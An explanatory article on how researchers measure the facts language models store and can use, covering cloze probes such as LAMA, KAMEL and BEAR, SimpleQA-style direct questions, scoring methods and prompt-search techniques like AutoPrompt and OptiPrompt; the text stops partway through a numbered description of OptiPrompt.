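# Measuring what language models store and what they can use: fill-in-the-blank probes and tests of complex task understanding

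## Storing a fact, recalling it and applying it

Knowledge probing tests which facts language models have picked up from their training text and what they can do with those facts. A language model is a computer program, nowadays a large neural network, that predicts text. Testers have to infer what a model has stored from its answers to questions, because its makers do not enter facts one at a time and nobody can read a list of them off the finished network. This is difficult because a model may have a fact stored but not produce it when asked, or produce it but fail to use it in working out something else.

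### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text of N tokens is the product of these separate predictions:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

The upright bar means "given". At each step the network turns the preceding tokens into a list of numbers and uses it to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If only three tokens could follow "Dante was born in", and Florence had a score of 5, Rome 3 and Paris 1, their probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

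To write an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

A network's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns tokens into scores. Training adjusts them to make the tokens that occur in the training text more probable. Whatever a model can produce about Dante without documents or tools must come from its parameters, which is why it is called "parametric knowledge".

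Left-to-right models, such as the GPT family, can use only the text before the gap. BERT, which Google released in October 2018, is a masked model with 340 million parameters in its larger version. Its developers hid tokens at random positions in books and Wikipedia articles and trained the network to restore them from the words on both sides. In "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", BERT can use the date, whereas a left-to-right model has to fill the gap before reaching it. Many early probes suited BERT because its blank can be anywhere in a sentence. With a left-to-right model, the blank normally comes last, unless the tester compares the probabilities of complete sentences.

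Many current models also write intermediate text, or thinking, before they answer. A tester can prompt for it by asking for step-by-step work (chain of thought), or a developer can train the model to produce it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used models whose thinking can be turned on and off without changing the parameters. Thinking helped even with simple questions about a single fact, where there is nothing to break into steps. Some of the gain did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with the repeated sentence "Let me think.", its accuracy on 1,000 difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Real thinking helped more, largely because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer. Scores with thinking on and with thinking off are therefore different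 measurements, even for a simple fact such as a birthplace.

### Cloze tests and triples

Wilson L. Taylor introduced the cloze test in 1953 to measure how readable a passage is. The tester deletes words from the passage at random and counts how many of them a reader can restore. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar pattern, such as a circle with a piece missing. Taylor distinguished the method from the ordinary sentence-completion exam, in a passage that Matuschak quotes in *Taylor, W. L. (1953). "Cloze Procedure"*. In an exam, the examiner chooses which words to remove so that each one checks a specific point of information. By Taylor's standard, "Dante was born in ___" is an exam item, but researchers who test language models call it a cloze probe.

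The facts for these probes usually come from a knowledge base, a database that links things by named relations. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, describe its basic unit, the triple, as a subject, a relation and an object. (Dante, born-in, Florence) is a triple. Wikidata, a public sister project of Wikipedia, is a well-known collection of triples. To make a test item, the tester writes a template for the relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", fills in Dante as the subject and leaves the object blank. The model ranks candidate tokens by probability, and the tester checks whether Florence comes first or near the top.

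### Four questions about Dante's birthplace

The same triple can give rise to quite different tests.

| What the model has to do | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | "Dante was born in ___" | Florence |
| Answer a direct question | "In which city was Dante born?" | Florence |
| Answer the reverse question | "Which poet was born in Florence in 1265?" | Dante |
| Solve a problem that needs the fact | "Which river flows through the city where Dante was born?" | The Arno |

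The answer to a direct question is the object of the triple, and the answer to a reverse question is the subject. The reverse question includes the year because more than one poet comes from Florence. Solving the river problem requires a second fact, about Florence.

A language model that can complete a sentence stating a fact may still fail to answer a direct question about it, whereas a person can nearly always do both. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small models the capitals of fictional countries, so that earlier training could not help. One copy of a model first learned 1,000 capitals from plain statements only ("The capital of A is B"). Another copy learned the same capitals from statements and also from questions, commands and other formats. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical plain statements. Afterwards,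 both completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts tested. When prompted with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the statements-only copy never produced the capital, while the copy trained on mixed formats did so 97.7% of the time.

Since the two copies had the same training on the new capitals, the difference must come from the earlier practice with formats. Quadrupling the training on the statements left the failing score at zero. But practice raised the score for "X's capital is" only from 3.9% to 16.5%. These models had 410 million parameters, and a commercial chat model has been trained on far more ways of asking, so it would be surprising if one failed this completely.

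Much larger models also have trouble with reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model can name the club when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the club. Twelve of the 13 models they tested did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but none had the same difficulty when choosing the answer from a list.

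A model might correctly answer both "Where was Dante born?" and "Which river flows through Florence?" but fail to name the river that flows through Dante's birthplace. It might also name the Arno without having stored his birthplace, because it associates Dante with Tuscany and the Arno is Tuscany's best-known river. A single correct answer does not show how the model reached it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes three routes. In memorisation, the model repeats something stored. In comprehension, it can still answer when the form of the question changes. In reasoning, it has to construct the answer.

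### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had 929 high-school students listen to lists of up to 48 words, arranged under category names such as "weapons" (bomb, cannon) or "crimes" (treason, theft). The students then wrote down whatever they could remember, half of them on sheets that showed the category names. On the list with 48 categories and one word in each, students with the category names recalled on average 19.8 more words than the others, or 126% more.

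Both groups had been treated the same until the moment of recall, so the words that the unaided students missed could not simply have been lost from memory. Tulving and Pearlstone described such words as available in memory but not accessible. Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of a person who cannot recall an acquaintance's name but remembers it later or easily recognises it among other names.

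A cue such as "weapons" can also help someone guess, because it narrows the options. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this using data on how often people name each word when given its category, and found that guessing could explain only a small part of the difference. Experiments that give hints to language models need a similar check, because a paragraph about Dante's Tuscan childhood may help a model retrieve "Florence" or may just make Florence the obvious guess. The comparison with human memory comes from Calderon and colleagues, who do not claim that language models work the same way.

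### What counts as knowing a fact

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gives the most permissive definition of knowledge in common use. A model knows (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it predicts the missing object in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". The paper introduced LAMA, the cloze probe that later ones copy or respond to. On this test, the larger BERT did about as well as a knowledge base that a conventional system had extracted from text. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand. They acknowledged that other wordings would give better or worse results, so they called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows.

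However, one correct completion is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". It is odd to say without qualification that such a model knows the capital of Germany.

Calderon and colleagues set the bar much higher: a model knows a fact only if it gets the fact right however the question comes. They use two direct and two reverse questions per fact, in different wordings, and collect eight answers to each. The grade of a question q is

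g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and the model knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for every one of the four questions. Five right answers out of eight give 0.625, which passes, while four out of eight do not. Even this can be too strict for some purposes. A model that always gives Florence as Dante's birthplace, but cannot find Dante when the question starts from Florence, has what a reader looking up birthplaces needs.

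For storage, by contrast, Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks. In both, the model sees the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. It has to continue the text in one task and answer a question about it in the other. They turn thinking off for both tasks because a model that can think might work the answer out from other facts.

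Other researchers test whether a model can use the facts it has stored. In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) first collected the facts that a model could already complete correctly, then trained it on a new task that used only those facts. For example, when asked where Barack Obama studied, the model had to choose a sentence that named Harvard over one that named Stanford. Every model failed on some facts that it had previously completed correctly. Across models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones were missing fewer facts but were no better at using the facts they had. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between lacking a fact and being unable to use it does not depend on which models were tested.

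Philosophers have proposed stricter and looser versions of this idea. Fierro and colleagues adapt a strict account, in which a model must also accept everything that follows from a fact and nothing that contradicts it. They take a looser one from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which believing the fact must usually lead to correct predictions on relevant matters. They applied both to Llama 3, an open model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the fact and answered that platypuses have fur, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Given these answers, the model knows that platypuses are mammals on Austin's account but not on the strict one.

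Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The researchers attributed the disagreement partly to slightly different ideas of what knowledge is. Safavi and Koutra had noticed the same thing in the technical literature in 2021, where studies reached different conclusions because each set its own standard for "knowing".

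Storage, recall and application are more usefully treated as separate abilities. A model has encoded, or stored, a fact if it can reproduce the fact under at least one favourable condition, such as when prompted with the context in which it learned the fact. Recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to an ordinary question. Application means using a fact or rule to reach a result that does not merely restate it.

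### Deciding what to fix

Suppose a publisher builds a study aid for Italian literature, and its model names the wrong river when asked which one flows through Dante's birthplace. The publisher can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether to pay for more training data, reword the prompt, or try to improve the model's reasoning.

If the model cannot produce "Florence" under any condition, even after a passage about Dante that leads up to it, the model probably does not store the fact. Calderon and colleagues associate such failures with the original training, where the remedies are a larger model or wider data. But the tester may not have found the right prompt yet.

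If the model completes the passage but fails the direct question, training it on more text about Dante will probably help little. Elicitation, such as better wording, a few examples or letting the model think first, may be enough to bring the fact out. Further training can also help without teaching the model the fact again. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, practice with question formats on unrelated facts made new facts retrievable, and much of the benefit remained when the practice answers were wrong. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Greedy decoding shows only the most probable answer, and the right one may be among the improbable ones. Rewarding the model on the rare occasions when it produces the right answer can make recall reliable, but only if that answer turns up at least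 occasionally.

If the model can name both Dante's birthplace and the river in Florence when asked about each, its problem is combining the two facts. The publisher should then test whether the model does better when it thinks before answering, or when it has to name the city before the river. A fill-in-the-blank test would not have revealed this problem, and more Dante biographies would not have given the model anything it lacked.

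## Building and scoring a fill-in-the-blank probe

The design of LAMA, the 2019 cloze probe, still affects how researchers measure stored facts. Petroni and colleagues wanted to compare language models with the software then used to extract facts from text for knowledge bases. So they needed questions with known answers and, for most of the facts, a Wikipedia sentence that the software could process.

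### Turning facts into sentences

LAMA has four parts. Google-RE consists of facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues used its places of birth, dates of birth and places of death, 5,527 facts in all. Three relations reveal little about a model, so they added T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples automatically matched with Wikipedia sentences. They took 41 relations from it, with at most 1,000 triples for each, for a total of 34,039 facts.

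The other two parts test different kinds of knowledge. One uses 11,458 facts from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations, such as what things can do or what people use them for. These facts cover 16 relations. The other uses 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering test based on Wikipedia. The researchers chose questions that make sense without their original passages.

For Google-RE and T-REx, the researchers wrote one template per relation by hand. ConceptNet grew out of a collection of ordinary sentences, so instead of writing templates, they found a sentence for each fact that contained both the subject and the object, and blanked out the object. They rewrote the SQuAD questions one by one, turning "Who developed the theory of relativity?" into "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

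Petroni and colleagues justified using a single template for each relation by comparing the model to a conventional knowledge base, where each relation can be queried in only one way. If the relation is named "works-For" in the database and the user types "is-working-for", the query returns nothing.

The blank always replaces the object. To ask about the subject, a tester can use the reverse relation, such as "contained by" instead of "contains". The blank never replaces the relation, because people can express one relation in many ways, most of them several words long, and it is unclear which wording should count as correct.

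### Giving every model the same choices

Every answer in LAMA is a single token. For longer answers, such as "Buenos Aires", the tester has to decide how many partial answers the software should keep while building the full one, and whether to adjust scores for length. Petroni and colleagues left out longer answers because these choices would affect the score and obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure.

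This rule excludes many facts, and the excluded facts vary by model. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, found that one version of BERT splits 32% of 194 country names into several tokens, while RoBERTa, a later masked model from Facebook, splits 88%.

Vocabulary size also affects scores, because it is harder to rank the right token first among more candidates. ELMo, one of the models in the original comparison, has a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens, while BERT has about 30,000. The researchers therefore let every model choose only from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models had in common. A tester who adds another model may have to shrink this list and drop more questions, namely those whose answers are no longer on it.

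Some questions have several right answers, so before ranking the candidates, Petroni and colleagues removed any answer that their data listed as valid other than the one in the answer key. For "Sodium sulfide consists of ___", the key has sodium, but the larger BERT ranked water first, sulfur second and sodium third. Sulfur is also correct, and removing it would move sodium up to second place. If the data doesn't list sulfur, though, the model loses a place for giving a right answer. Wiland and colleagues report that LAMA marks "Denmark" wrong as a country bordering Germany because the key has "Poland", which suggests that the filter misses some answers or that later testers did not always apply it.

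### Scoring one question

Precision at k, or P@k, is 1 for a question if the right answer is among the model's k highest-ranked candidates and 0 if it is not. One of the published examples is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". Conti was a composer, and the right answer is Florence. Petroni and colleagues give the larger BERT's first five candidates with the logarithms of their probabilities. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, raising e to the power of each one gives the probability:

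| Rank | Candidate | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | −1.8 | 16.5% |
| 2 | Florence | −1.8 | 16.5% |
| 3 | Naples | −1.9 | 15.0% |
| 4 | Milan | −2.4 | 9.1% |
| 5 | Bologna | −2.5 | 8.2% |

P@1 is 0 because Rome comes first, and P@10 is 1 because Florence is in the top ten. Rounding hides Rome's lead, which is at most about 1.7 percentage points. Neither score shows that the model gives these five Italian cities about 65% of the total probability but hardly distinguishes between the first three.

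Both scores depend only on the right answer's rank, not on its probability. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", BERT ranks Hamburg fourth, behind Hess, Hermann and Schmidt, with a log probability of −7.5, or a probability of about 0.06%. That is about 300 times lower than the probability for Florence, yet both questions get a P@1 of 0 and a P@10 of 1. Testers who have the probabilities should therefore keep them along with the ranks.

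The spelling must also match the answer key. BERT completed "Gordon Scholes is a member of the ___ political party" with "Labour", which counts as wrong because the key has "Labor", the Australian party's spelling.

To get an overall score, Petroni and colleagues first averaged the questions within each relation and then averaged the relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with 1,000. T-REx has two one-to-one relations (such as "capital of"), 23 many-to-one relations and 16 many-to-many relations. BERT's average P@1 was 74.5% on the first group, 34.2% on the second and 24.3% on the third, which gives

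(2 × 74.5 + 23 × 34.2 + 16 × 24.3) / 41 = 32.3%

A different mix of relations would have given a different total for the same model, so the scores for each relation are more informative than the total.

### What BERT scored in 2019

The larger BERT did best overall of the six language models that Petroni and colleagues tested. They compared it with two kinds of conventional system:

| Part of LAMA | BERT, P@1 | Conventional system, P@1 |
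|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10.5% | 7.6% (relation extraction) |
| T-REx | 32.3% | 33.8% (relation extraction) |
| ConceptNet | 19.2% | none tested |
| SQuAD | 17.4% | 37.5% (DrQA) |

The relation extraction system extracted triples from the Wikipedia sentences that stated the facts. An "oracle" helped it with entity linking, which means matching a name in the text to the right database entry. If the system found any triple with the right relation in a sentence, the oracle supplied the correct subject and object, even if the system had picked the wrong ones. Without this help, the system scored 6.1% on T-REx. BERT had no text to consult and still came within 1.5 points of the assisted system, but both scores are less impressive given that the frequency baseline reached 22.0%.

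DrQA, which finds relevant articles and extracts an answer from them, was clearly better than BERT at putting the right answer first. The gap was much smaller when the right answer only had to be in the top ten, where DrQA scored 63.5% and BERT 57.1%. On T-REx, BERT had the right object in its top ten about 60% of the time and in its top 100 about 80% of the time. Petroni and colleagues thought other software might be able to use these lower-ranked answers.

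They also warned that a good score does not show that BERT understood the sentences it learned from, because it might only have learned "associations of objects with subjects from co-occurrence patterns". One of their results fits this explanation. BERT did better on objects that its training text mentioned often, but frequent mention of the subject did not help in the same way. If BERT were recalling facts about particular people, we would expect frequent mention of the subject to help too.

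### KAMEL: long answers, numbers and lists

In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) dropped the single-token rule and tested left-to-right models. Their probe has 234 Wikidata relations with 200 test questions each, or 46,800 in total. Answers can be any length and can be whole numbers, including years. Each answer comes with its alternative names from Wikidata, so "USA" counts as well as "United States of America". They also removed questions whose subject contains the answer, such as which sport the Kenya national rugby league team plays.

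A left-to-right model can keep writing indefinitely, so the tester has to show it when to stop. Kalo and Fichtel place up to ten solved examples of the same relation before each question. The examples separate multiple answers with semicolons and end with a percent sign, and the model usually copies this format.

Questions can have up to ten right answers, so P@k no longer fits. Kalo and Fichtel use precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the model gives. (Recall in this sense is a scoring term, separate from the recall of a stored fact.) They take the languages that Natalie Portman speaks as an example. The data lists English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. If a model answers English, Spanish, French and Italian, three of its four answers are right, so precision is 75%. It has found three of the five languages, so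 recall is 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The best model Kalo and Fichtel tested was OPT-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. With ten examples, it had an F1 of 52.9% on LAMA but only 17.6% on KAMEL. KAMEL's wider range of relations explains only part of the drop, since the model still scored 24.0% on KAMEL's questions about the 40 relations that the two probes share. Kalo and Fichtel drew their facts at random from Wikidata, which is full of obscure entries. The model scored zero on "shares border with", mostly because the questions were about small municipalities.

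The model also did poorly on numbers. Its guesses at birth years were off by 59 years on average. Kalo and Fichtel's method gives a guess zero whether it is off by one year or by 400.

The format may have caused some of the other failures. Scores fell sharply when a question had several right answers, perhaps because the solved examples often had only one answer each and didn't make it clear that the model should give a list. Alternative names made a smaller difference, raising the overall score from 16.1% to 17.6%.

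### BEAR: ranking whole sentences

KAMEL's method doesn't work for masked models such as BERT, which fill gaps but don't write answers of arbitrary length. LAMA's method is awkward for left-to-right models because the blank isn't always at the end of the sentence.

Wiland and colleagues avoided both problems by having the models score complete sentences. To test whether a model knows the capital of Uganda, they fill the template with each possible answer in turn and compare the log-likelihoods, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences. Their illustration has four options:

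| Sentence | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

The model gets the question right because the true sentence has the highest score. The first two scores differ by 0.9, so the model gives the true sentence about 2.5 times the probability of the next one. Answers can be any number of tokens long, so the same test works for models with different vocabularies.

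For a left-to-right model, the log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Masked models do not define such a probability, so Wiland and colleagues use the pseudo log-likelihood instead. They hide one token at a time, record the log probability the model assigns to it, and add up the results.

A word split into several tokens can look more probable than it should. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and if the tester hides only "uven", the model can easily restore it from the pieces on either side. When hiding a token, Wiland and colleagues therefore also hide any later tokens of the same word. They recommend adding the log probabilities instead of averaging them, because the last piece of a long word is nearly certain given the others, so averaging would favour long words. The resulting score is not a true probability, but this matters less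 because BEAR only compares sentences scored by the same model.

The dataset has 7,731 questions on 60 relations. Each question has one right answer, and within a relation every answer is correct equally often, so always choosing the most common answer does not help. Wiland and colleagues preferred well-known subjects, partly because they thought LAMA's obscure Wikidata entries gave an unfair advantage to models trained mainly on Wikipedia. They also wrote three templates for each relation and reported the average.

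A model that chose at random would score 4.7%. The larger BERT scored 19.9%, while the medium-sized GPT-2, a left-to-right model with about as many parameters, scored 19.0%. Size and newer training mattered much more than the type of model. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, scored 66.9%.

These percentages are not comparable with LAMA's, because BEAR usually gives the model about 23 options to choose from and LAMA gives it about 21,000 tokens. Choosing an answer is also a different ability from producing one. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested had no particular trouble with reverse questions when they could choose from a list. BEAR is useful for comparing models whose probabilities the tester can read, but a high score does not guarantee that a model will answer correctly when it is asked a question without a list of options.

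### SimpleQA: direct questions for chat models

People normally use chat models by asking them questions, and many commercial services do not provide the probabilities that LAMA and BEAR require. Testers have therefore turned to short, direct questions. The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (answer: Michio Sugeno).

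SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which OpenAI paid people to write. Each question must have a single answer that will not change, so writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed. Writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and Wei and colleagues estimated from the results that about 3% of the test is faulty.

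Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. LAMA did not need the last category because a model that ranks tokens always has a first choice. A chat model can say that it doesn't know. Wei and colleagues combine two percentages into an F-score. One is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the other is the share it gets right out of those it attempts. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

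F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Out of every 100 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, got 28.9 right, got 36.1 wrong, and left 35.0 unanswered. Its F-score was 2 × 28.9 / (100 + 65) = 35.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2 right, got 60.8 wrong, and left only 1.0 unanswered, for an F-score of 38.4%.

Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score can reward guessing. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that threshold is 17.5%. They suggest instead giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −p for a wrong one, where the tester chooses p. If p is 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets −7.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-4o gets −22.6, which reverses their F-score ranking. Someone who wants to use a model without a search tool may prefer this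 kind of score, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, but it is a weaker measure of how much the model has stored.

### Cleaning up the questions

SimpleQA has problems beyond the estimated 3% of faulty questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of its questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that a third of all the answers were dates. They reduced the test to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting or dropping answers on which sources disagreed. They also removed questions whose sources restrict how AI companies use their pages. At several stages they favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

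A score of 60% on such a test therefore does not mean that a model knows 60% of facts in general. Haas and colleagues also classed 7.3% of the questions as needing several steps rather than recall alone, for example to work out the age gap between a painter and his wife.

The grading also changed. For numbers, the answer key now specifies an acceptable range. For example, 8,282 UN Volunteers served in 2019, and any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct. If a model lists several possible answers without settling on one, the grader treats the question as not attempted.

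The test works only if the model has no access to tools, since models with tools score almost perfectly. Haas and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models without tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, 55.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 52.3%. By December of that year, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

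*SimpleQA Verified* still has many obscure questions, and a model may fail one because its training text hardly mentioned the fact. FACTS Parametric, a test introduced in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), reduces this problem by using questions that interest many users and whose answers are all supported by Wikipedia. Its makers also kept only questions that were difficult for models. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors on the test than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

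### Models that decline to answer

A model's score also depends on how readily it guesses. In the comparison by Haas and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 50.9% of all the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2%. But Claude Opus 4 attempted just over a third of the questions, and about 54% of its attempts were correct, the same as for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4 may have stored fewer facts, or it may have withheld many answers it could have produced. The scores alone don't show which, especially as a model that attempts fewer questions probably attempts the ones that are easier for it.

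The research group Epoch AI keeps models from declining questions by telling them to guess. When it asked the questions without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, according to the group's *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 it began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should give their best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then withdrew its older scores. The new scores are better for comparing what models can recall, though they will include some lucky guesses.

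The testing firm Artificial Analysis instead measures knowledge and guessing separately. Its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The net score counts wrong answers against a model, but not declined questions. Of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon did not answer correctly, it answered 11% wrongly and declined most of the rest. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, these figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right.

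Claude Fable 5.1 therefore produced more correct answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a better balance of correct to wrong answers. How often a model guesses can also change between versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A tester who looked only at the correct answers might conclude that the newer model had learned more facts, when it may just have been guessing more often.

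## Choosing the wording: why a wrong answer can hide a stored fact

A model can fail a cloze question because it lacks the fact or because the sentence is a poor way to ask for it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) give an example from BERT in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and the right answer, Microsoft, second. For "DirectX is created by ___", it ranked Microsoft first. Microsoft's probability was about 11% both times, but Intel's fell from 35% to 10%, which raised P@1 from 0 to 1.

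A model may have learned a fact from sentences unlike the tester's template. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the score from any single template as a lower bound on what the model knows, as Petroni and colleagues had done for LAMA. If BERT gets 32% of the facts right, it has stored at least that many. The other 68% are a mix of facts it lacks and facts it has stored but didn't produce with that template. This reasoning assumes that every right answer comes from a stored fact, so lucky guesses weaken it.

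### Templates that don't fit the answer key

Some of the failures on LAMA come from the marking. Besides rejecting "Labour" for "Labor", LAMA marks "dogs" wrong in "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" because the answer key has "dog". The larger BERT gave "dogs" a probability of about 74% and "dog" about 9%. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) gives another example. The smaller BERT completed "Snowdon is located in ___" with "Wales", which is true, but the answer key has "Europe". The relation being tested is "continent", but the template doesn't specify that the answer should be a continent.

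A template's wording can lower the score for a whole relation. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) noticed that "[S] is affiliated with the ___ religion" calls for an adjective, such as "Christian", while the answer key has nouns, such as "Christianity". The smaller BERT scored 0.6% on this relation. When Jiang and colleagues used "[S] who converted to ___" instead, the score rose by 60 points. If the score for one relation is near zero, a tester should suspect the template first.

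### Searching for better wordings

Jiang and colleagues collected up to 40 candidate prompts for each relation by mining and paraphrasing. For mining, they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words that connect them. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "[S] was born in [O]". In "The capital of France is Paris", the important word, "capital", comes before both names, so they analyzed the sentence's grammar to decide which words to keep. For paraphrasing, they translated a prompt into German and back to get variants with the same meaning.

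They then tried each candidate on separate Wikidata facts, about 950 per relation, and kept the best one. This raised the P@1 of the smaller BERT (110 million parameters) from 31.1% to 34.1% on T-REx. Even tiny changes could matter. Replacing "in" with "at" in "[S] plays in ___ position" added 23.2 points for that relation.

Most of the improvement came from repairing a few bad templates. LAMA's own templates scored below 1% on religion, citizenship, playing position and musical genre. By Zhong and colleagues' figures for each relation, the gains on these four alone would raise the average over all 41 relations by 3.4 points, more than the net gain of 3.0. Changes on the other relations roughly cancelled out.

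Jiang and colleagues got further by combining prompts. They scored each possible answer o with a weighted sum of its log probabilities under the different prompts:

s(o) = w₁ log p₁(o) + w₂ log p₂(o) + … + w_T log p_T(o)

The weights add up to 1, and the researchers chose them to make the right answers as probable as possible on the training facts. For "owned by", the prompt "[S] is owned by ___" had a weight of 0.485 and "[S] was acquired by ___" had 0.151. The combination reached 39.6% for the smaller BERT and 43.9% for the larger one. When each distinct answer counted equally, so that common answers no longer dominated, the smaller BERT's gain shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8.

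At least one of the candidate prompts gave the right answer for 52.6% of the facts. This figure is harder to interpret because each extra prompt gives the model another chance to guess right. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing right on each prompt would succeed at least once in 40 prompts 87% of the time. A real model's guesses tend to resemble each other, so the effect is smaller, but this kind of score is still not a safe lower bound on how many facts the model stores.

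Adolphs and colleagues kept LAMA's templates but put solved examples before the question. For "Rodmarton is a ___", about an English village, the larger BERT's top prediction was "farmer". With the example "Nantmor is a village." before the question, it gave "village" a probability of 75.5%. It may partly have copied the word, since after an example about an airport it ranked "town" first and "village" second, at 14.7%. Across T-REx, ten examples with similar subjects raised P@1 from 32.5% to 44.8%, slightly more than the weighted combination did. The relations that gained most had ambiguous templates, which suggests that the examples helped by showing what kind of answer to give. On Google-RE's birth and death facts, the examples lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%.

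### Training a prompt

AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, creates prompts that don't have to be readable. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the prompt consists of the subject, a fixed number of "trigger" tokens and the blank. At each step, the software replaces one trigger token with another that should make the right answers more probable. It finds the replacement using the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the output. For citizenship, the result was "[S] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___". With five trigger tokens per relation, the smaller BERT scored 42.2%.

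Zhong and colleagues then removed the restriction to real tokens. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. In the smaller BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers. Their method, OptiPrompt, uses embeddings that need not correspond to any token. For each relation, the training works as follows:

1. Write the prompt as the subject, five adjustable embeddings and the blank. The embeddings can start with random values or with those of the words in a hand-written template.
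2. Insert the subjects of some training facts, such as Dante for "born in", and note the probability p that the model gives to each right object.
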